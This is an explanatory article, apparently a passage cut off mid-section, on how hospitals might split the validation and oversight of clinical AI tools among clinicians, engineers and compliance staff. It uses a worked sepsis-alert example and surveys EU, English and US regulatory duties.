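# Dividing the oversight of clinical AI among clinicians, engineers and compliance staff

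## Three questions about one clinical AI tool

Clinical AI is software that uses machine learning to inform, draft or carry out part of a patient's care. Hospitals use it to estimate which patients are getting worse, read scans, write notes and, lately, carry out small tasks without waiting for a person. Before a hospital relies on such a tool, someone has to check whether it is safe for patients, whether it works reliably as software, and whether its use is lawful. The people who can answer one of these questions usually cannot answer the others. A physician can judge whether an alert makes sense for a patient but will rarely learn that a data feed broke overnight, and the engineer who repairs the feed may not know which of the affected patients were in danger.

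One response is to divide the work among clinicians, engineers and compliance staff. Each group validates the part it understands, and together they decide whether to use, restrict or withdraw the tool. Three-role oversight is a convenient name for this arrangement, though it simplifies what hospitals do. No known standard prescribes exactly this split, nobody appears to have run a trial of it, and published schemes usually have more members. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* (2026) reviews literature that generally recommends a body of data scientists, developers, clinical experts, ethical and legal experts, and patients' representatives. At the hospital described in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (2025), medical leadership, lawyers, cybersecurity staff and frontline clinicians all shaped the rules for one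 tool. Most of these people fit under one of the three headings, with cybersecurity under engineering and law under compliance, but patients' representatives do not.

### What the tools do

Risk scores estimate the chance of a future event, such as a dangerous infection, from data in the patient's record. Image readers flag possible findings in scans, and can move a head CT scan with suspected bleeding up the radiologist's list. Tools built on large language models write text, such as a summary of a long record, a draft reply to a patient's message, or advice to a clinician. Agents carry out a series of steps in other software. *Generating Real-World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) mentions a programme in Utah that allows AI models to refill prescriptions.

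The harm a wrong output can do depends on what stands between it and the patient, and Poursoltan and colleagues distinguish four possibilities. In silent deployment, the tool runs on live data and logs its output, but nobody giving care sees it. With a human in the loop, a member of staff reviews each output and decides whether and how to use it. With a human on the loop, the tool acts first; staff check some of its actions afterwards and take over the cases it passes to them under criteria set in advance. In an automated arrangement, the tool does the task at scale and people handle the exceptions. The researchers expect many tools to keep a human in the loop permanently, and they do not treat automation as the natural end point.

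Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, would choose among these positions by risk, with a human in the loop for high and medium risk and a human on the loop for low risk. They add a "human in command" who holds final authority over the system. They illustrate the rule with examples but do not test it, and it may be hard to apply to an AI system that talks directly to patients. Poursoltan and colleagues give such a system as a standard case of on-the-loop oversight, because no clinician is present in each conversation. If its mistakes could do serious harm, the rule would require a human in the loop, but there may be too many conversations for that.

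### Safety, reliability, compliance, and how to check them

Clinical safety means freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to patients when staff use the tool in real care. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* excludes information governance, financial risk and legal risk from this definition. Reliability means that the tool performs consistently as specified, on the data and systems where it runs. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework that the US standards institute is now revising, adds that the performance must hold for a given time and under given conditions. This matters in hospitals, where conditions seldom stay the same. Compliance means that the tool and its use conform to law, regulation, accreditation rules and contracts. These duties vary by country and by type of tool.

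Validation, in the standard sense that NIST adopts, means confirming with objective evidence that something meets the requirements for a specific intended use, so a tool can be valid only for a particular use. Evidence that a score works for adults in an emergency department does not carry over to a maternity ward, where the score may be worthless. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* (2026) accordingly puts defining the use before any testing: which patients, in what setting, for which decision, at what time, compared with what, and leading to which actions. Analytical validation then establishes that the device, processing steps and data transfer perform as intended, and clinical validation establishes that the output has the claimed relation to the patient's condition. Beyond both, *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* (2026) calls for evidence on the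 whole pathway, including what clinicians do with the output and what happens to patients.

Local validation is the same exercise on a hospital's own patients, data and workflow before use, and a silent trial is a common way to do part of it. Poursoltan and colleagues list what a silent trial can measure for a risk score. One measure is discrimination, or how well the score ranks patients who will have the event above those who will not. Another is calibration, or whether, for example, about 20% of patients given a 20% risk have the event. A silent trial can also show how many alerts to expect and how the score performs in subgroups of patients. It cannot show whether care improves, because nobody acts on the output.

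A good result can also become outdated because of drift, a change in a tool's performance that follows from changes in patients, practice, data or software. *An operational guide to translational clinical machine learning in academic medical centers* (2024) gives the example of the coronavirus pandemic, when new diagnosis codes came into use and models trained on the old ones performed worse from 2020 on. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* (2026) points out that laboratories cause less obvious shifts when they change a batch of reagent or buy a new analyser. Several such changes may happen at once, which makes the cause hard to isolate. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (2025), a study of a score used across the US Veterans Health Administration, cautions that the changes it found among the score's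 inputs probably occurred together.

### Who can see what

A clinician asks whether the tool's alert fits the patient's condition, what a colleague would do on seeing it, and what would happen if it were wrong. In the English health service, the clinical safety officer, a senior clinician trained in risk management, oversees the resulting evidence. The hazard log lists each way the product could harm a patient, along with the likely clinical impact, the controls, and the final risk assessment. The clinical safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is safe to release. Once the tool is in use, incident reports and reviews of individual cases add to both.

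But clinicians see patients one at a time, so they would hardly notice the error rate rising from 10% to 15%. When the tool misses a patient, there is also no alert for anyone to review. Even clinicians' reviews are ambiguous evidence, because clinicians are subject to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Poursoltan and colleagues observe that a clinician who barely edits an AI draft may have received a good draft or may not have read it closely. Treating the human answer as the truth is also risky. In a study they cite, of AI that extracted quality measures from hospital records, human error accounted for nearly half of the disagreements between the AI and the human reviewers.

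Engineers examine things clinicians cannot: the inputs, the data pipeline, the software version, the response time, and error rates over thousands of cases. Their evidence consists of test results, logs and monitoring dashboards, but it has gaps. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review covering many industries, lists 19 obstacles to monitoring, including corrupted data and changed formats that spread unnoticed through a pipeline, and true outcomes that arrive late or never. Engineers need those outcomes to calculate error rates, but sometimes cannot observe them because somebody acted on the prediction.

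The specification itself may also be unsafe. A safety engineer with nearly 40 years in the field argues in Communications of the ACM that testing can show only whether software matches its requirements, and that virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements. The argument rests on hundreds of accident reports, with examples from aircraft, spacecraft and industrial plants, so it applies to clinical AI by analogy. The analogy is fair because an engineer can prove that an alert fires at the score given in the specification without learning whether that is the right time to call a nurse.

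The compliance officer works mainly from the regulator's clearance, the vendor's statement of intended use, the contract, the privacy assessment and the audit trail. The officer can use these documents to show that the hospital obtained the approvals it needed and meets their conditions. Clinicians and engineers are unlikely to spot that a licence covers only adults, or that a contract lets the vendor change the model without notice. But the documents describe the tool as it was approved, and the tool now in use may differ. The officer cannot tell whether it does without clinical or technical help.

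### Reviewing an output and overseeing a tool

When a hospital assures patients that a doctor checks everything the AI produces, it is describing the review of single outputs, which is a different job from overseeing the tool. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates the two jobs into two nested layers. The framework grew out of a seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers.

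Their main medical example is a CT scan of the head. The inner layer is the task of finding an acute bleed. It contains the AI tool, the radiologist or emergency clinician who reads the scan, and the protocols and image archive they work with. The tool highlights suspect regions and gives a probability. The outer layer is the oversight of that task. It contains a senior radiologist who audits decisions, clinical safety officers who look out for drift, the software that records diagnoses for audit, and the time the hospital sets aside for oversight.

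Suppose the tool mistakes a harmless calcification for a bleed. The radiologist notices and corrects the report, which Gaube and colleagues call real-time oversight. This patient is safe, but the tool has not changed and will make the same mistake again, perhaps when a more tired radiologist is reading. Somebody has to collect the corrections and find the pattern in them. In the paper's example, a clinical safety officer reviews the pattern, a radiology governance committee limits the tool to certain groups of patients, and a clinical lead suspends its use for the affected conditions, informs the digital team and reports to the vendor. This is systemic oversight, which deals with the tool across many cases. A third kind, compliance oversight, enforces regulatory and contractual obligations. Under the paper's general definition, compliance officers monitor in real time, but in the radiology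 example they audit periodically and act after serious incidents, which sounds much closer to what a hospital could staff.

These kinds of oversight do not correspond to the three professions. In the radiology example, senior radiologists, safety and quality teams and system designers share the systemic work, and one radiologist can both use the tool and oversee it. This overlap makes handoffs necessary, in which work, information or responsibility for a tool passes from one role or organisation to another. It is also why hospitals create named roles. A clinical owner is responsible for the tool's use in a service. A technical owner inside the hospital is responsible for its operation, even when a vendor built it. A governance committee approves, restricts, monitors and withdraws tools.

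Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that the outer layer can fail when incomplete logs or broad averages hide clinically important errors, when responsibility is spread so widely that nobody acts, or when compliance criteria lack clinical detail. They tried their scheme on four fields, including hiring and air traffic control, and found it useful for exposing unclear responsibilities, but they did not measure whether it reduces harm.

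### An invented sepsis alert

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and delayed treatment can be fatal. A hypothetical hospital has 10,000 admissions a year, 600 of which (6%) involve sepsis. It is considering an alert that fires for 60% of patients with sepsis (its sensitivity) and stays silent for 85% of patients without it (its specificity).

The alert then fires for 360 patients with sepsis and misses 240. Among the 9,400 others it fires for 15%, or 1,410. The share of alerts that are right, the positive predictive value, is

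360 / (360 + 1,410) = 20%,

or about one in five. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. The alert gives the right answer for 83.5% of admissions, but a tool that never fired at all would be right for 94%.

A clinician would ask how the alerts affect care. An alert that prompts a nurse to reassess a patient can be worth having even if only one in five is correct, since the hospital would see only about five alerts a day. The 240 missed patients are a worry if staff are reassured by the absence of an alert, but much less of one if they keep screening as before. Timing also matters, because an alert that fires an hour after the doctor has ordered antibiotics counts as a success in the statistics but doesn't help the patient.

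The engineer asks how the 60% sensitivity was measured. With 600 cases of sepsis, the true figure could be anywhere from about 56% to 64% because of chance alone, and a different definition of sepsis in the records could move it further. The engineer also asks whether laboratory results reach the software in time and what it does when one is missing. A compliance officer asks whether the vendor claimed these figures for patients like the hospital's own, whether the approved use covers every ward on the list, and whether the alert performs much worse for some groups of patients, which could put the hospital in breach of discrimination law.

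Suppose the laboratory now switches from milligrams per decilitre to millimoles per litre when it reports lactate, a blood measurement that rises in severe sepsis. The model was trained on the old units, so when a dangerous 36 arrives as a 4, the software treats it as a healthy value. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (2021) describes changes of scale, such as kilograms to grams, as common in industry and says that they often derail a model. Assume that the alert now fires less often for all patients, so sensitivity falls to 40% and specificity rises to 90%. The second row of the table gives the result.

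| Per 10,000 admissions | Sepsis cases on record | True alerts | False alerts | Missed patients | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As specified | 600 | 360 | 1,410 | 240 | 20% |
| After the change of units | 600 | 240 | 940 | 360 | 20% |
| On wards where 2% have sepsis | 200 | 120 | 1,470 | 80 | 8% |
| When early treatment averts 90 cases | 510 | 270 | 1,500 | 240 | 15% |

The alert misses 120 more patients, but one alert in five is still right, so to the nurses the tool seems as good as before, and they like getting fewer alerts. An engineer could notice that the number of alerts had fallen by a third or, better, that the lactate values had jumped, but would need a clinician to say what a lactate of 4 means and which patients staff should now look at again. The problem also concerns the compliance officer, because the hospital is running the tool on inputs nobody validated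 it for. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability* sets the rule that after a change in how inputs map to the model, the hospital should reassess the performance claim against the intended use.

A change of intended use is harder to notice because the software stays the same. The hospital might extend the alert to wards where only 2% of patients have sepsis. Only one alert in thirteen would then be right, even if sensitivity and specificity held, which nobody should assume. Or the hospital might keep the same wards and let the alert start antibiotics under a standing order, with a clinician checking afterwards. That moves the human from in the loop to on the loop, and 1,410 unnecessary looks at a patient become 1,410 unnecessary courses of treatment. In either case, the engineer's dashboard shows no difference, but the clinician faces new hazards and the compliance officer has to find out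 whether the tool's approval covers the new use. The *Communications of the ACM* column describes a similar case, in which guidance software that was safe in the Ariane 4 rocket led to an explosion when it was reused in the Ariane 5.

The last row of the table shows the opposite problem. Suppose the alert works, and early treatment stops 90 of the 360 correctly flagged patients from developing sepsis. Those 90 now appear in the records as false alarms. Measured sensitivity drops from 60% to 53%, and an engineer who sees only the numbers would suspect drift. Poursoltan and colleagues warn of this confusion. Distinguishing a successful intervention from a failing model requires a study design that can estimate cause and effect, ideally with randomisation.

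### Passing one check and failing another

NIST cautions that addressing the characteristics of trustworthiness one at a time will not make a system trustworthy, partly because improving one can weaken another. For example, a technique that protects privacy can reduce accuracy when data are sparse. More basically, a tool can have any one of the three properties and lack another.

A reliable tool can be unsafe. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, then treats only the patients with the best outlook, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds treatment from the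 patients who would have benefited.

In a made-up example of the mechanism, 100 patients have slow tumours, and 70 of them survive six months with or without treatment. Another 100 have fast tumours, and 50 of them survive with treatment but only 30 without. While the centre treats everyone, the model has an AUC of 0.60. AUC, a common measure of discrimination, is the probability that the model ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, with ties counting half. Under the new policy, 20 more patients die, and the AUC rises to 0.70 because their deaths match the model's prediction. The paper proves that this can happen under simple conditions, with one yes-or-no feature and an earlier policy of treating everybody or nobody. Under the same conditions, a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has changed no outcomes and was no use for the decision. An engineer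 who watched only discrimination would have reported an improvement. The safeguard here is an oncologist who knows how fast-growing tumours respond to treatment and has a say in what the model is used for.

Compliance does not guarantee reliability either. The day after the laboratory changed its units, the sepsis alert's approvals, contracts and privacy assessments were all still in order. Conversely, a language-model tool might draft accurate notes for months, with clinicians checking each one and no patient harmed, while sending every conversation to a vendor that had never signed a data agreement with the hospital.

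## What laws, standards and accreditors ask of each role

Like formal standards, laws and accreditation schemes for clinical AI do not appear to require that oversight be divided among clinicians, engineers and compliance staff. Most rules bind an organisation, either the company that makes the tool or the hospital that uses it, and let it choose who does the work. Some specify who should be involved, with England's safety standards calling for a clinician, EU device law for a regulatory expert, and a recent American standard for the board and the chief executive. These documents are good evidence of what hospitals and manufacturers must do, but not of whether doing it makes patients safer.

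### Makers and users under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It distinguishes the provider, usually the company that develops an AI system and sells it under its own name, from the deployer, the organisation that uses it, such as a hospital that buys a sepsis alert. The heaviest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk, and most of those duties fall on the provider.

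Article 16 of the EU AI Act lists the provider's obligations. According to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, an unofficial copy of the amended text, the provider must run a quality management system, keep technical documentation, put the system through a conformity assessment before sale, and correct it if it does not comply. Article 14 also requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it while it runs. They should also be able to keep automation bias in mind. An alert that ordered antibiotics and gave nobody a way to cancel the order would fail the oversight requirement, however accurate it was.

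According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, hospitals, as deployers, must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The text doesn't specify a profession, so a radiologist could qualify, as could a trained nurse or, for some tools, an engineer. Agent Liability EU, a commentary site, interprets the paragraph as requiring named persons with documented competence and an escalation path. That would be sensible practice, but it goes further than the wording. Authority may be the hardest of the four conditions to meet, because a junior doctor can be competent enough to see that an alert is wrong and still have no power to switch it off for the ward.

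Article 26 also requires the hospital to follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, keep any logs under its control for at least six months, and make sure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. Engineers would do most of this work. If the hospital has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger people, it must suspend use and tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority. After a serious incident, it must immediately tell the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

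A hospital would need clinicians, engineers and compliance staff to do this well, but the Act does not require them to meet or agree. Article 26 expressly leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, so a hospital could give all of these tasks to one department.

Under Article 25, a hospital can also become a provider without intending to. This happens if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies such a system, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. A hospital that retrained its sepsis alert, or let the alert start treatment when the vendor had sold it only to advise, might well become a provider. It would then have to meet all the obligations in Article 16, and its technical and compliance staff would have to produce evidence that they had previously only read.

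The original provider must help the new one. Under the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act this summer, this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. If the supplier of a general-purpose language model includes this restriction in its terms, a hospital that builds a diagnostic assistant on the model may take on the provider's duties without any right to the documents it needs to fulfil them.

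### When these duties start, and for which tools

None of the duties for high-risk systems binds a hospital yet. The amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, including medical devices. Late technical standards were one reason. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, since updated) records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on the provider's quality management. Companies that follow a harmonised standard are presumed to comply, so the missing standards leave them, and the hospitals that read their paperwork, with less basis for judging compliance.

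Lawyers had long disagreed about whether the high-risk rules cover AI medical devices, since device law regulates them too. Taylor Wessing, a law firm, considers that the political agreement of May 2026 settled the question and that the rules do cover them. According to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026), this applies only to devices that need an assessment by a notified body, an outside organisation that checks products before sale. Software in the lowest risk class, which the manufacturer certifies itself, therefore stays outside the high-risk rules for devices.

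This boundary may move again. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed revising medical device law, and the medtech chapter of Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that the changes would put some software into lower risk classes. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* (2026) warned in January that the proposal might exempt medical devices from the AI Act's high-risk requirements altogether. The proposal is a separate bill from the Omnibus, so the May 2026 agreement does not settle it.

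Some hospital tools fall under Annex III instead, including systems for triaging emergency patients. The earlier date applies to these tools, and hospitals that use them have two extra duties. The hospital must tell patients that such a system helps to make decisions about them. If it is a public body or provides a public service, it must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first use, describing the groups affected, the specific risks to them, the human oversight, and what happens if something goes wrong. Under this part of the Act, a patient whose CT scan an AI device moves up the radiologist's list has no such right to be told, unless the device also counts as a triage system.

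The Omnibus also provides for reducing the overlap with device law. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify which requirements it will limit because device law already protects people equally well. Under the official text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it can limit requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25. The manufacturer's duty to design for oversight (Article 14) could therefore shrink where device law gives equal protection, but the hospital's duty to staff the oversight (Article 26) would remain because it falls outside that range.

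Older tools may stay outside the EU AI Act for years. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a high-risk system that reaches the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though a separate rule applies to systems meant for public authorities. A private hospital could run two similar image readers in 2029, one first sold in July 2028 and the other that September, and have Article 26 duties for only the newer one. The law would allow the hospital to oversee them differently, though doing so would be odd.

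For now, the main duty on staff competence is mild. Article 4 used to require every provider and deployer to ensure that its staff had sufficient AI literacy. Since the Omnibus, they must take measures to support the development of that literacy, but need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. The duty covers all AI systems, including the note-writing and scheduling tools that the high-risk rules don't cover. It is hard to say whether one online course would satisfy it.

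### The manufacturer's compliance expert

Article 15 of the EU Medical Device Regulation requires every manufacturer to have at least one person responsible for regulatory compliance. A non-EU manufacturer's representative in the Union must have one too. The Medical Device Coordination Group's non-binding *Guidance on Article 15 of the medical device regulation (MDR)* (2023) explains the job.

The person needs either four years of experience in regulatory affairs or quality management for devices, or one year and a degree in law, medicine, pharmacy, engineering or another relevant science. The law requires only one such person, who could be a doctor, an engineer or a lawyer. A company with fewer than 50 staff and turnover or assets of no more than €10 million may use an outside contractor. The Commission's December 2025 proposal would drop the detailed qualification rules.

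This person has to ensure that the company checks each device before release, keeps its technical documentation current, follows up devices after sale and reports incidents. The person also has a duty concerning signed statements for devices under clinical investigation. According to the guidance, the existence of a document does not show that it meets the rules. The person may look at whether test reports are valid and whether the technical file reflects the latest changes to the product. This work goes well beyond filing, but it is still a check on whether the company followed its procedures. The manufacturer remains responsible for showing that the device conforms.

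Article 15 also protects the person from any disadvantage, such as dismissal, for doing the job properly. The AI Act gives no comparable protection to a hospital clinician who suspends a popular tool. Article 26 requires that the clinician have authority and support, but these may not be enough if the chief executive has publicly backed the tool.

A hospital does not need a person responsible for regulatory compliance unless it takes on a manufacturer's obligations. A hospital compliance officer who reads a vendor's certificate is relying on someone with a defined role and legal protection, but device law does not define the officer's own role. Hospitals that build their own tools are in a different position because the Medical Device Regulation exempts devices made and used within one health institution from most of its requirements, on certain conditions.

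### England's pair of clinical safety standards

England divides responsibility most explicitly between maker and user, with a clinician on each side. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health IT, and DCB0160 to the organisations that deploy it, such as hospital trusts, general practices and social care providers. Both standards call for a clinical risk management process, safety documents and a clinical safety officer. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* dates the first versions to 2009 and the current ones to 2018, and estimates that thousands of these officers now work in industry and care.

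The officer starts work on a new tool by identifying ways it could hurt someone. For the sepsis alert in the earlier example, one entry in the hazard log might be that the alert fails to fire because a lactate result arrives in the wrong units. The manufacturer's officer can foresee this hazard in general and have the software reject any result without a unit, but only the hospital's officer can find out that the laboratory plans to change its units in March and arrange for the digital team to be told beforehand.

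Before lowering the risk recorded in the log, an officer needs an engineer to establish whether the software really rejects such a result. But the clinician holds the formal role. Under the standards, engineers contribute evidence to the clinician's judgement and do not share the decision. Clinical safety also excludes legal risk, so a good safety case is little evidence that the tool is lawful to use.

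Under DCB0160, the adopter's work overlaps with the developer's. According to NHS guidance, adopters should make sure that the developer complies with DCB0129, carry out their own clinical risk assessment, and not adopt a product that fails the standards. If the product is a medical device, they also have a second set of risk documents to read. In *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971*, Shahidipour (2026) names ISO 14971, the international standard that device makers use to manage risk, as the other key standard for health IT. A manufacturer's ISO 14971 file covers the device as designed, but a hospital still has to assess the device in its own wards.

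The two standards have less legal force than the guidance suggests. Care organisations have a duty only to "have regard to" them, so they can depart from them for good reason. Parliament has since strengthened the underlying law. Since July 2025, the government can issue information standards that organisations must comply with, and a further change from February 2026 extends that duty to IT suppliers. But the 2018 versions keep their old status until NHS England issues new ones.

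New versions are being prepared but are not yet published. Before drafting, NHS England held 11 focus groups between January and July 2025 with manufacturers, care providers and safety officers. All of them wanted the requirements to stay mandatory but found gaps, including AI governance, collaboration between organisations and complex interactions between systems. They also wanted stronger monitoring after a tool goes live, and participants considered current enforcement insufficient. The consultation that followed, advertised in the NHS's *Clinical Risk Management* listing, closed on 11 September 2026.

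These findings come from people who work with the standards. Many of them have an interest in keeping the standards, so their support for mandatory rules is not surprising and their criticisms carry more weight. If even safety officers say that the standards do not deal adequately with AI, a hospital cannot assume that a complete hazard log covers drift or a vendor's unannounced update.

### US device law and the tools outside it

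In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software, and its rules mostly bind manufacturers. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes decision-support software from the definition of a device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse a medical image or a signal from a diagnostic instrument. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline. It must advise health professionals, not patients. The professional must be able to review the basis of the advice independently, without relying primarily on the software.

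A program that finds bleeding on a CT scan fails the first condition and is a device. A program that compares a patient's record with a published guideline and shows the doctor the relevant passage is probably exempt. The sepsis alert is harder to classify. It uses the patient's record and is meant for a nurse, but if the vendor keeps the formula secret, the nurse can hardly review the basis for the score. The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026 and relaxed parts of it, for instance for software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. The Cures Act also excludes software for administrative support and, within limits, for keeping patient records. These exclusions may cover some tools that draft notes.

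An exempt tool reaches the hospital with no FDA review of its accuracy, on the grounds that a professional can check each piece of advice. The law does not require the hospital to give the professional time to do this, or to find out whether it happens. Automation bias also makes careful checking less likely. So the tools that most need local validation may arrive with the least evidence from a regulator.

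Manufacturers of AI tools that are medical devices must follow the FDA's quality-system rule, which since February 2026 has incorporated ISO 13485, the international standard for quality management at device makers. ISO 13485 requires that a member of management be responsible for the quality system and that design reviews include representatives of the functions concerned along with other specialists. These reviews are about as close as device law comes to requiring several professions to decide together, but the manufacturer holds them before any hospital has seen the product.

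A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer of an approved AI device make specified updates without a new marketing application each time. According to Lee and Choi (2026), in *Diverging regulatory DNA in adaptive medical AI*, the FDA expects the plan to contain the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the original application. Lee and Choi contrast this with the EU, where control of changes centres on conformity assessment and there is little scope for authorising them in advance.

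Suppose the sepsis alert is a device and its plan allows the vendor to retrain the model every year, as long as sensitivity on the vendor's test data stays above a set limit. Each new version is lawful, and the hospital's compliance officer will find the clearance in order. But the hospital validated last year's model on its own patients, and the new one may behave differently on its wards. The technical owner cannot tell from the clearance whether to repeat the silent trial, so somebody has to find out about the update in time and decide how much local testing to redo.

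Lee and Choi acknowledge that the American approach needs good data and constant monitoring, and that developers and healthcare institutions often share the burden. They expect it to work best in well-resourced settings. Their perspective piece presents no new data, but their expectation is plausible because a small rural hospital may have nobody who can compare two versions of a model.

American hospitals have some legal duties of their own. Federal privacy law requires a hospital to have a contract with any vendor that handles identifiable patient information on its behalf. Hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to. These duties give compliance staff clear work when the hospital takes on a vendor and after a death or serious injury, but little in between.

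### Accreditors and voluntary standards

Accreditation could fill some of this gap, because hospitals care a great deal about keeping it. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, the largest US hospital accreditor, issued guidance on responsible AI with the Coalition for Health AI, whose roughly 3,000 members include health systems, patient groups, universities and AI companies. The voluntary guidance covers governance, privacy, data security, monitoring, confidential reporting of safety events, bias and training. It recommends that governance involve clinical, technical and compliance experts, executives and the people the tools affect. Of the American documents, this one most resembles three-role oversight, but it only recommends who should take part and doesn't require each group to validate its part.

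In May 2026 the Coalition for Health AI (2026) followed up with playbooks that suggest how to put such controls into practice. More than 150 people helped write them. They cover AI policy, organisational structure, resources, management of the tool over its life, risk and impact assessment, data, third parties, and education with feedback. Each organisation is meant to interpret them in its own context, so a community health centre can use them, but it is also difficult to say that anyone has failed to follow them.

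The playbooks also provide a framework for a voluntary certification from the Joint Commission, which in May was still developing it and expected to release it soon. Certification would give a hospital a reason to assign owners and keep records, and its board could ask for the certificate. It could also reward hospitals for paperwork, depending largely on whether surveyors ask to see a tool that the hospital restricted or withdrew, or only the policy for doing so.

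The Healthcare Standards Institute's ANSI/HSI 2800:2025, which became an American National Standard on 17 December 2025, calls for board oversight and makes the chief executive and other senior leaders accountable for AI governance. It covers procurement, development, deployment and monitoring, and calls for clear routes for escalating problems. According to the institute's announcement, board members and chief executives need not be technologists. That is reasonable, but somebody still has to tell them, for example, that a sepsis alert misses 40% of cases, and explain whether that is acceptable. The standard is voluntary, and the institute promotes certification to it, so its account of the benefits is partly advertising.

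Some hospitals get less direction than this. A 2026 guide for Ontario hospital boards, published on Mondaq, began when one hospital was preparing for its accreditation survey and found that neither the accreditation standards nor its insurer's list of risks mentioned AI as a matter for the board. The guide argues that the board still has a duty to oversee AI, because provincial law requires it to govern and monitor what the hospital does. It proposes four tiers of risk. The chief information or technology officer can approve tools in the lowest tier, but the board must pass a resolution beforehand for those in the highest, which includes AI agents. Under these tiers, riskier decisions go to people with more authority. A hospital could reasonably want this as well as three-role oversight, which involves people with different knowledge.

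### Where the manufacturer's duty ends

The invented example of the laboratory that changed its units shows how these rules can fit together or leave gaps. The manufacturer's product worked as specified, and the fault arose in the hospital's own data.

If the alert is a high-risk device under the new EU rules, the hospital will be responsible for those data from August 2028, because it controls the input. It will also have to monitor the alert and, where relevant, inform the provider. The manufacturer must already follow up its devices after sale, but it can investigate only the failures it hears about. In England, the hospital's safety officer and the manufacturer's should each have the hazard in their log, so each has somebody to call. This can still fail if the laboratory manager does not know that a change of units concerns either officer.

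In the United States, if the alert were a device, its clearance would remain valid. The hospital would have to report a death to which the alert may have contributed, but staff would first have to suspect the alert, and they are unlikely to suspect one that stays silent. If the alert were exempt from device regulation, this reporting duty would not apply. Only the contract, the general duty of care to patients, and any governance the hospital had chosen to set up would remain.

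The table lists the main duties by role. The AI Act and the FDA's rules bind organisations, so the table places the duties they impose under the role that would most naturally do the work.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Clinical staff | Technical staff | Compliance staff | Joint decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 16 | Providers, from August 2028 for medical devices | Advise on what an overseer needs to see | Design the tool so that people can interpret, override and stop it | Conformity assessment and documentation | Not required |
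| AI Act, Article 26 | Hospitals as deployers, from August 2028 for medical devices | Oversee use, with competence, training, authority and support | Check input data, monitor, keep logs | Notify the provider and the authorities | Not required |
| Medical Device Regulation, Article 15 | Manufacturers and their EU representatives | No named duty | No named duty | One qualified person ensures checks before release, current documents, follow-up and incident reports | Not required |
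| DCB0129 and DCB0160 | Manufacturers, and care organisations in England, which must have regard to them | Safety officer oversees the hazard log and safety case | Supply evidence on causes and controls | Confirm that the manufacturer meets DCB0129 | Not required |
| FDA device rules | Manufacturers, and hospitals for incident reports | Recognise harm that a device may have caused | Validate the device and its planned changes | Applications, quality system, incident reports | Only in the manufacturer's design reviews |
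| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI guidance | Hospitals that choose to follow it | Take part in governance | Take part in governance, monitor tools | Take part in governance, privacy and reporting | Shared governance recommended |
| ANSI/HSI 2800:2025 | Organisations that adopt it | Raise safety problems | Monitor for drift | Align governance with regulation | Board oversees, chief executive is accountable |

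## The arguments for and against dividing the checks

No law or standard requires a hospital's clinicians, engineers and compliance staff to decide together, so a hospital needs its own reasons to have them do so. The usual alternative is to trust the treating clinician to catch the tool's mistakes. Several recent papers argue that this works badly, and *Who's really in the loop?* (Abulibdeh et al., 2026) calls it more symbolic reassurance than real protection. Even if they are right, three groups may not do better. Dividing the checks lets people look for different defects, but it also slows decisions and lets each person rely on the others to catch mistakes.

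### Why the treating clinician cannot be the only check

The legal scholar Price (2025), in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, describes governance at three levels. A regulator or national body reviews the product, the hospital tests it in its own setting, and the clinician judges whether it works for the individual patient. He thinks clinicians carry too much of this burden and are poorly prepared for it. Many smaller hospitals have no staff for local testing, so their clinicians end up doing that too.

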